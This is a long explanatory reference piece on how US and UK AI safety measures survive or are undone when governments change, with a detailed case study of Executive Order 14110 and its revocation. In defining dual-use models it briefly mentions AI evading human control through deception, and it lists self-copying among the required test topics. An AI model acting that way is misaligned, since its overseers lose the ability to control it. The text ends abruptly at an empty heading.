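# Durability of AI safety policy across changes of government

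## How governments set AI safety policy and how their successors undo it

AI safety policy consists of the laws, orders, agency programmes and agreements through which governments try to limit the harm that advanced AI could do. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, and much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A new government soon reversed some of it. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and reported the revocation to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he revoked with a single signature that day, by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

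What a new leader or legislative majority must do to end an inherited measure depends a good deal on the measure's legal form. A US president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing a statute can require the support of sixty senators. Even so, a president who cannot repeal a law may still be able to leave it unenforced. A measure's durability therefore includes whether it still has legal force, whether anyone still does what it was meant to bring about, and whether it still has staff and money, and it can lose one of these without losing the others.

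### What it takes to end each kind of measure

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that it has the force of law only where the president draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute grants. Orders stay in force after their author leaves office, but a new president can revoke one immediately and without consulting anybody, unless Congress has written its contents into statute. Richards traces one order that made federal contractors post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush signed it in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. The last three acted within about a month of taking office.

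Agency guidance documents, which explain how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its powers, are nearly as easy to undo. An agency can withdraw guidance without asking for public comment unless a particular statute requires it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024).

Regulations are harder to make and to undo. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to bind the public must normally publish a proposal, take comments, respond to the significant ones, publish a final text and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. The White House's regulatory office reviews the more significant rules during this process. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) point out in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that repeal also counts as rulemaking, so an agency that wants to drop a rule must go through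 the same process again.

Estimates of how long US federal rulemaking takes vary widely. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* puts the median at 401 days from first notice to final publication, excluding litigation. Research described in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) gives a median of twelve months and a mean of eighteen, with roughly a tenth of rules taking more than three years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found an average of about four years across 16 rules it studied closely in 2009. Those were major rules, which probably explains much of the gap, and a rule binding the largest AI developers might well be major too.

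The agency also needs reasons that a court will accept. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that a change of policy does not face a stricter test than a new policy. But the agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing course, and may sometimes have to address its earlier factual findings. In the 1980s, for example, the Supreme Court agreed with an insurer that the federal road-safety agency had acted arbitrarily when it dropped a standard requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy recounts.

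Court challenges were a serious obstacle for agencies during the first Trump term. Brookings' *Examining some of Trump's deregulation efforts* reports that agencies won 58 and lost 200 of the challenges tracked by the Institute for Policy Integrity, a success rate of 22 percent. Agencies' usual success rate averages 69 percent across eleven studies, according to Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*. In *Tired of Winning*, Davis Noll found that the agencies kept exceeding their statutory limits and skipping required procedures, and did not think the judges' politics explained the losses.

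This protection is less reliable now. Since 2025 agencies have used the exceptions to public comment much more freely, including the one for "good cause", which courts have treated as something close to an emergency power. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies issued about 31 percent of their final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 without notice and comment. Many of these rules take effect immediately, so a court ruling that the process was unlawful may come too late to matter for the firms involved. Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* also rates the outcome in court as less certain than in Trump's first term.

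The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives a new Congress a faster way to overturn a recent regulation. Both chambers can disapprove a rule by a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The president must sign the resolution, after which the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Congress has 60 legislative days from the rule's submission to act, and that the period restarts in the next session if Congress adjourns before it ends. The next Congress can therefore overturn a rule issued in the last months of a presidency. Congress used the Act once before 2017, 16 times in 2017, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025, according to *The Congressional Review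 Act in 2025* from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

Congress can also disapprove some documents long after an agency issued them. If an agency did not submit a document to Congress because it did not consider it a rule, a member can ask GAO whether it is one. If GAO decides that it is, the period for disapproval starts on the date of GAO's opinion, however old the document. The Regulatory Review counts ten such opinions requested by Republicans on Biden-era actions since January 2025. GAO found that eight of the actions were rules, and Congress had disapproved six of them by September 2026. They concerned federal land, but the procedure is not limited to land. AI guidance that an agency publishes without submitting it to Congress may therefore remain open to disapproval for years.

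A federal statute is the hardest form of AI safety policy to undo. Repeal takes both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In practice it also takes 60 senators, and no party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Budget reconciliation bills can pass the Senate by simple majority, but they may contain only provisions on spending, revenue and debt. A majority could use one to cut a testing programme's funds, but probably not to repeal a legal requirement to test.

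Much AI safety work rests on none of these forms. A successor who wants to close an office funded by annual appropriations can leave it out of the next budget and hope that Congress does the same. A voluntary agreement, under which a developer gives a government access to its models and either side can leave without penalty, ends when one side withdraws. Neither side has to issue a proposal or give reasons, and the public may not hear of it.

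Neither a new president nor Congress can repeal a state law. Only the state's legislature and governor can do that, or its voters where the state allows ballot measures, so federal opponents have to turn to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

All of this assumes American institutions. The ranking changes in a parliamentary system, because the party that forms the government usually controls the legislature too. Britain's Parliament can repeal any act by ordinary majority, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. A statute is therefore much less protected from a hostile successor in Britain than in the United States. It survives mostly because parliamentary time is short and governments are reluctant to use it on repeals. A new government can also leave some acts unstarted instead of repealing them, since many come into force only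 when a minister signs an order.

### Five ways to fail

Rescission, the formal withdrawal of an order, rule or guidance document, is the easiest failure to see because it has a date and a text. Critics can object to it and sometimes sue.

Reorientation, in which a government keeps a body or programme but changes its name, mission or priorities, is harder to judge. Staff may do much the same work after a renaming, or their work may change without one, and outsiders can't easily tell from a press release whether the work has changed. Both the American and the British AI safety institutes have been renamed since they were founded in 2023.

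Measures that are not yet final when a government changes are easy to abandon. A bill that has not passed when a legislature's term ends normally dies, and a successor who dislikes it can drop it without a vote by not reintroducing it. Unfinished regulations are nearly as vulnerable. Every recent US president who took over from the other party has begun by freezing rules still in preparation.

A new government can delay measures that have passed but not yet taken effect. Many AI laws spend time in this state because legislators tend to give companies a year or more to prepare. The first Trump administration's opening memorandum told agencies to postpone the effective dates of recent rules for 60 days and to consider proposing longer delays (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Changing a rule's effective date amends the rule and legally requires the same procedure as any other amendment,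 but a short postponement may end before a court can review it.

The last way a measure is undone is that officials stop enforcing it or lose the staff and money to do so. Congress can cause this deliberately by forbidding an agency to spend money on a particular rule. The rule remains in effect, but the agency cannot pay anyone to apply it until the spending ban ends, normally after one fiscal year.

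### Law that stays on the books

The clearest AI example of non-enforcement is an export control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. It required licences for exporting advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

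The department did not formally repeal the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had been repealed. It also concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it could take effect. These findings had little practical effect because GAO cannot force an agency to enforce a rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted.

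The rule still carried some risk for exporters even though the government was not enforcing it. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute and a later administration might take a different view of the press release. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government had never enforced it.

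Eighteen months passed between announcement and repeal, and the required procedure does not seem to explain the wait. The department made both the original rule and its repeal as interim final rules, which take effect first and collect comments afterwards. It probably had little reason to hurry, since the original rule was already not being enforced. The new government had called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", but its repeal kept one licence exception and the worldwide reach of a control on chips made abroad with American technology, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

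The TikTok law is a reason to doubt that statutes last longer than regulations. Congress passed it in 2024 to make the app's Chinese owner sell or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025. The statute allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. President Trump instead ordered 75 days of non-enforcement, as Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* recounts, without needing the sixty Senate votes that repeal would have required. He also had the Attorney General assure the app's service providers that they were not liable. Within a month of the ruling, Rozenshtein (2025) judged in *The TikTok Ban Withers Away* that non-enforcement had effectively nullified the law. A later order, the White House's *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay*, described enforcement by states or private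 parties as an encroachment on the executive's powers.

A measure's function can outlive its legal basis. The US government's AI testing centre, which the Biden administration announced within days of its 2023 executive order on AI, kept operating after President Trump revoked the order. Companies may also continue a practice they started because a rule required it, either because customers have come to expect it or because another jurisdiction still requires it.

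### One duty in three legal forms

Suppose a government wants every developer of a frontier model to send the Commerce Department the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities 30 days before release.

A president can require AI developers to report to the government by executive order, relying on an existing statute that lets the government demand information from industry. The next president can end that duty on the first day in office with one line in another order.

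Suppose the Commerce Department writes a reporting duty as a regulation and finishes it two years before the handover. To repeal it, the new secretary has to propose the repeal, explain why the reports are no longer worth their cost, take comments, clear White House review and publish the final text. At Cato's median pace, that takes about 13 months. Someone then sues, which could add a year or two, and the court may reinstate the rule. The secretary could skip the comments by claiming good cause, which is faster but gives the challengers a better case.

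A rule finished shortly before a change of government is easier to overturn than an earlier one, and harder to bring back. If Commerce had finished this rule in the last few months before the handover, the new Congress could have overturned it by spring with simple majorities and the president's signature. Commerce could not then have reissued it in substantially the same form without a new law.

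If the duty is in a statute, repealing it requires the votes of 60 senators. Repeal might take a decade or never happen, unless it is attached to a larger bill that both parties want.

In all three versions, though, the new secretary can tell staff on the first day to leave the reports unread, or reassign the staff. If the duty was in an order that the new president revoked, a later government that wants the reports back must issue a new order. Under the statute, a developer that stopped reporting has been breaking the law the whole time, and a later secretary can ask for the reports again without a vote in Congress.

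## What research on earlier policies says about which ones survive

Legal procedure determines what a successor can do to an inherited measure. Political scientists have counted how often successors use these powers, mostly with data from the US federal government that predate AI policy. Many use survival analysis, a statistical method also used in medical research to follow patients. It estimates a hazard rate, the chance that a measure ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Researchers can include measures that still exist when the data stop, because the method requires only the length of time they have lasted so far.

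### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied this method to US executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. She separated fixed features of an order, such as the political conditions when it was signed, from conditions that change later, such as who holds the White House. Orders that presidents signed while in conflict with Congress lasted longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes this to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them.

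Presidents leave most executive orders in place. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as awards and holiday closures, they found that 74 percent had never been revoked. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that also covers smaller changes, found that presidents revoked 31 percent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent. About half changed in at least one of these ways.

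A change of party raises the risk of revocation by less than one might expect. Lowande and Poznansky estimate that an order has, on average, an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the presidential term after it is issued. That chance is about 4.5 points higher if the next president comes from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Most revocations are by presidents of the same party as the one who signed the order, and 29 percent are by the president who signed it. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) cites a similar finding by the political scientist James Pfiffner, that the yearly number of reversals did not differ much after a change of party.

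Many revocations just clear out old orders. In 1986, a single order by Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive, and these make up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. In the supplement to their article, Lowande and Poznansky also found that the main political effects could be positive, negative or too small to detect, depending on which control variables they included. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust predictor.

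Lowande and Poznansky propose that some orders have results a successor can't undo. A president can sell land, release secret documents or deploy troops, and a later president who cancels the order does not recover the land or the secrecy. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders, such as those that only set up a task force or ask for recommendations. Most orders had hard-to-reverse results until the early 1950s, but only about one in five has since the Reagan years.

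These figures stop in January 2021 or earlier, and they may understate the risk today. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, according to *Between Two Fires*. Donald Trump's list of 78 revocations on 20 January 2025 was far longer, although it included memoranda as well as orders. Lowande and Poznansky had cited the federal Office of Environmental Justice as an example of durability, because Bush and Trump both opposed its work but left Clinton's order in force. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

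### Agencies

Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that the government had closed only 27 of the 421 agencies he studied, which seemed to confirm what many political scientists then believed, that government agencies almost never die. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies because it included only those in existence in 1923 or 1973 and missed any that came and went between those dates.

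Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, to list 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997. The government had closed 251 of them, or 59 percent, by the end of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article gives 62.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a change of name alone, or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one. His opening example is the Republican Congress that took office in 1995 and targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but moved most of the staff and work to the Geological Survey, which survived.

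Party control mattered much more for agencies than for executive orders. An agency's risk of closure at any given time was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared them. Lewis estimated the largest increase, 236 percent, for agencies that began under one party's full control and then faced the other party's full control. Agencies based on statute were about half as likely to close as those based on executive action.

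The party measure is crude, because Lewis had to assume that a president from the other party opposed the agency. He found little evidence that size protected an agency, at least when he measured size by whether the agency had its own budget line.

### Programmes and statutes

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied individual federal programmes rather than agencies. They followed 2,059 programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress often restructured, cut or ended programmes, and was most likely to do so when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that created them. Programme terminations rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration, for example.

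Programmes are most at risk in their early years. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited the study's finding that a programme has a four to five percent chance of changing form or ending in each of its first ten years. Over a decade, that compounds to between 34 and 40 percent. Every AI safety measure in this reference is in its first decade.

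Statutes change too, often through amendments that leave the law in place. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) asked why Congress leaves some significant laws as it passed them and soon strengthens or weakens others. They examined the political conditions under which the laws passed, especially divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate. According to a project report on their later work, listed in the grants database Grantome, Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government.

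That is the opposite of what Thrower found for executive orders, but the two results may be compatible. A president who faces a hostile Congress has an incentive to sign moderate orders, which a successor has less reason to revoke. A bill that has to satisfy two parties may be vague or awkward, and Congress then has to amend it. The outcomes also differ, since revocation ends an order while an amendment may strengthen a law.

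### Why some measures last

Patashnik argues in his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* that a reform lasts if, after it passes, it creates groups with a stake in keeping it and changes how the affected organisations work, so that they would lose by going back. Airline deregulation is one of his cases. After Congress gave up control of fares and routes in 1978, airlines reorganised their networks and new carriers entered the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set the fares, closed in 1985, leaving no agency with an interest in bringing the old system back. The 1986 tax reform, which traded special tax breaks for lower rates, had no such defenders, and Congress soon began adding new breaks.

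Political scientists call this policy feedback. Their standard example is Social Security, the US public pension, which tens of millions of people receive and vote to protect. Feedback differs from the irreversible results that Lowande and Poznansky measured. If a president opens federal waters to drilling, the oil companies that invest there will lobby against closing them, which is feedback. The oil they have already extracted is an irreversible result, because it stays extracted even if the lobbying fails.

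The law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs applied similar reasoning to entrenchment in a 2015 article, *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*. They argued that politicians can entrench a policy by changing who has political power, with much the same effect as the legal rules lawyers usually have in mind, such as a constitutional clause or a requirement for more than a simple majority. For example, politicians can make it easier or harder for certain people to vote, or strengthen a friendly interest group and weaken a hostile one. The next majority can still repeal the policy by an ordinary vote, but it is less likely to want to, and the policy's opponents are less likely to win office.

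The political scientist Terry Moe argued in the 1980s that American agencies are awkwardly built because the groups that win a political fight know they may lose the next one. They therefore write detailed rules, fixed terms and independent boards into an agency's design to keep it out of their opponents' hands later. But the same rules also bind the people who wrote them and can make the agency less effective. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that the tactic makes less sense in a parliamentary system, where the next governing majority can simply rewrite the rules.

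Insulating a policy from opponents also restricts the party that does it, so not every party that fears defeat will choose to. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2002) presents a formal model of two sides that expect to alternate in power. A party that expects to govern most of the time would mostly be restricting itself. Insulation is most useful to an electorally weak side that has an unusual chance to set policy, since its opponents will run the agency for most of the following years.

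Lewis noticed a problem with these theories. Careful design protects an agency very little if a later government can close it altogether. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), he found that agencies insulated from the president last longer than others. It is hard to know how much of this is due to their design, because an agency with enough support in Congress to win protection at the start may also have enough to survive without that protection.

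### Surviving three changes of party

A moderate risk of repeal adds up over several changes of government. Suppose, hypothetically, that a measure has a 30 percent chance of repeal each time the presidency changes party. Its chance of surviving three changes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in three. The three most recent changes, in 2017, 2021 and 2025, happened within eight years.

The calculation uses the same risk for every change of party, although in a two-party system the second change brings the measure's own side back to power. If that side never repealed it, the measure would face only two risky handovers, and its chance of survival would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. But presidents also repeal their own party's measures, as the figures on executive orders show, and they can do so in years with no change of party.

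It also assumes that all measures are equally fragile. Suppose instead that half have a 10 percent risk of ending at each change of government and half have a 50 percent risk. The average risk is 30 percent at the first change, but among the survivors it falls to about 24 percent at the second and 19 percent at the third, because more of the fragile measures have already ended. About 43 percent of the original group survives all three changes. This may partly explain why older programmes look safer.

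The calculation also doesn't account for repealed measures that a later president brings back, as George W. Bush did with the order on union notices, or for measures that stay on the books but aren't enforced, like the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Predictions for an AI order, a testing office and a state law

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly instructed agencies to write guidelines, prepare reports and collect information from developers. Most of that falls in the easily reversed category. Even so, adding Lowande and Poznansky's figure for an opposing successor to their average gives only about a 15 percent chance of revocation in the next term. That estimate was much too low for an order that the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal, because averages over thousands of mostly routine orders are a poor guide to one that has become a campaign issue. The work on irreversible results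 is more useful here, since it predicts that continuing duties will end with the order but anything agencies have already published will remain.

The prediction for a small testing office is worse than for an ordinary agency. The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 without a statute, when the parties shared control of Congress. From January 2025 it faced a president from the other party, which also held both chambers. Multiplying Lewis's estimates for those two conditions gives a risk of termination roughly three times what it would have been under a president from the party that created it and a divided government. The lack of a statute roughly doubles the risk again. These figures are approximate, partly because the directory Lewis used leaves out small offices. He also did not count renaming as termination, so an office that kept its staff but got a new name and a different mission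 could count as a survivor. The National Biological Service suggests another possible outcome, in which a larger body absorbs the staff and much of the work.

A state law should last longest, although none of these studies covers state legislation, so this prediction is loose. It has the protection of a statute, and in a state where one party holds the governorship and both chambers for many years, it seldom faces a hostile majority. Maltzman and Shipan's follow-up results also suggest that legislators in such a state will be slower to amend the law than if the parties had shared power when it passed.

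Patashnik's account is less encouraging for such a law, because the benefits of AI safety rules are spread thinly over the public while the costs fall on a few wealthy developers with a strong incentive to lobby against them. A law that makes developers hire safety staff or pay for outside audits would at least give some people a professional interest in keeping it.

A law may stop working even if no legislature or court changes it. The political scientists Galvin and Hacker study what they call policy drift, in which a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. A law that applies only to models above a fixed amount of computing power is vulnerable to drift. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, dangerous models can fall below the threshold and no longer be covered.

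## The 2023 US executive order on AI and what outlived its rescission

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set continuing duties and one-off tasks that agencies could finish before a successor took office. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it the most comprehensive US policy on AI up to that time.

### What the order required

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and consists mostly of instructions to agencies. Only a few provisions applied to private companies. The most important was section 4.2, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one.

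A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. The order classed one as dual-use if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

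Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, so the order also had a numerical test. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

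Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. The order did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it gave the government no power to stop a release.

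Biden had no AI statute that let him require reports from companies, so he used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents prepare industry to supply the national defence. The Act lets a president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" but doesn't require any president to do so, and Congress has to renew most of it every few years.

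The order also directed the Commerce Department, under a law on international emergencies, to propose rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rules would require them to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks.

The rest of the order assigned tasks to dozens of federal agencies and offices, usually with a deadline. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and for generative AI, which produces text or images. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear or biological threats. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, was to set minimum safeguards for agencies' own use of AI.

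The executive order used federal research funding to encourage companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen purchases and customers, since a customer could in principle buy part of a dangerous virus. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

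### How much agencies had done by January 2025

Agencies finished most of these tasks within fifteen months. According to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), the Biden administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order, except for a few with 2025 deadlines. This was the administration's own tally, and meeting a goal often meant publishing a report or starting a programme.

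OMB issued its memorandum on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, and OSTP issued the screening framework for DNA suppliers in April. In July NIST published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, and Commerce published a report advising against restrictions, for the time being, on models whose weights anyone can download. By then at least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

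Commerce met the 90-day deadline for the reporting requirement by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. The Defense Production Act allowed this without rulemaking. But the survey was a single request, and the order called for continuing reports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a regulation to collect them until 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

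Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model above the threshold or acquire a large enough cluster. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get 14 days to fill in an incomplete answer and seven days to clear up any remaining points. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

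Few companies would have had to do this. The bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 firms and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The threshold was higher than the computing power used to train virtually every model then in use. But xAI probably used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, so the duty ended at about the time it would have begun to cover models on the market.

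The bureau also had to explain why a law about military supply covered AI safety tests. It argued that arms makers were building AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure against attack. It added that the government needed test results to prepare the defence industry for foreign adversaries that might use such models to develop weapons. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that some Republicans in Congress called this a misuse of the Act. The dispute gave the next administration a reason to drop the rule.

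The bureau also had little time to finish the rule. It had 131 days between its proposal and the inauguration, and the comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election. At the median pace for federal rules, 401 days, the rule would have become final in October 2025. To finish by inauguration day at that pace, the bureau would have had to publish its proposal by mid-December 2023, seven weeks after Biden signed the order. Even if the bureau had finished the rule in late 2024, Congress could have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act.

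The Commerce Department proposed the rule for cloud companies in January 2024, nearly a year before the handover, but never published a final version.

### From the party platform to the Action Plan

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and to support AI development based on free speech and "human flourishing" in its place. Donald Trump won the election in November and revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

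Trump's Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) revoked Biden's AI order as one item in a long list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI. Agency actions taken under the revoked orders did not end automatically. Order 14148 told two White House policy councils to review all of them and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

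A separate memorandum that day froze unfinished regulations across the government, including the proposed rules for AI developers and cloud companies. ARI expected civil servants to stop new work and keep existing programmes running until the new leadership had reviewed them, as they usually do after a change of president.

Trump signed an order specifically on AI three days later. The working sections of Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025), revoke no existing AI policies, although its opening states that the order does so. The order directed three presidential advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct a new goal, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant every available exemption until they could do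 so. The order gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on AI, and the advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.

OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, about when the 180 days ran out. The Plan described the new memorandum on AI use as "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration", as quoted in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (2025) by computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and law professor Andrew Selbst. Also on 23 July, Trump signed an order to keep what he called "woke AI" out of federal purchasing.

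The Action Plan nonetheless covered several of the same subjects as the order Trump had revoked. It recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It relied on agency programmes and agreements with companies, and did not restore the order's reporting duty.

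The Trump administration soon looked beyond Biden's AI policies for rules to remove. In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public to identify any federal statute, regulation, guidance or administrative process that unnecessarily hindered the development or use of AI. The request covered laws that Congress passed long before anyone regulated AI.

### What lapsed, what changed and what continued

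The table lists the main measures connected with Biden's order, including two orders on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity that he signed in his last week in office.

| Measure | What it rested on | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers and cluster owners | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended; the proposed rule never became final |
| Reports from cloud companies on foreign training | Order 14110, using emergency powers | Stalled at the proposal stage |
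| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI (M-24-10) | Two statutes and Order 14110 | OMB replaced them in April 2025 (M-25-21) and kept most of the structure |
| Rules for buying AI (M-24-18) | Federal procurement policy and Order 14110 | OMB replaced them in April 2025 (M-25-22) |
| Chief AI officers | Order 14110 and M-24-10 | Continued, with more emphasis on adoption |
| Public inventories of agencies' AI uses | A 2020 Trump order and a 2022 statute | Continued |
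| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A statute passed in January 2021 | Still in place; the Action Plan called for revisions |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Order 14110 and research funding conditions | Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 |
| Pilot of a shared computing resource for researchers | Order 14110 and the National Science Foundation | Continued, with the Action Plan's support |
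| AI infrastructure order (14141) | A January 2025 order | Survived the first round; Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| Cybersecurity order (14144) | A January 2025 order | Trump amended it in June 2025 and kept much of it |

The US AI Safety Institute was not on Trump's list of revocations because the Commerce Department had set it up under its existing powers, not under an executive order.

NIST published its framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, although people often treat it as part of the order. Congress had instructed NIST to write it in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in the last weeks of Trump's first term. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. It does not set how much risk an organisation should accept, so one that tolerates a great deal of risk can follow it and change very little.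 A new government gives up very little by keeping a document like that. The Action Plan left the framework in place but called for NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change and diversity.

Agencies were to start applying the screening framework for DNA suppliers to grant recipients in spring 2025. On 5 May Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with the stated aim of making screening comprehensive and verifiable. The deadline passed in early August without a new framework. The policy lost momentum because of the delayed rewrite, even though both administrations wanted DNA orders screened.

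Trump's first list of rescissions, on 20 January 2025, included neither of the two orders Biden had issued that month, but he later treated them differently. Biden's infrastructure order offered federal land for AI data centres and tied them to clean energy. Trump also wanted data centres built quickly on federal land, but in July he replaced the order with one that dropped the clean energy conditions. He amended the cybersecurity order, deleting some sections and keeping others.

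### The old and new memos, clause by clause

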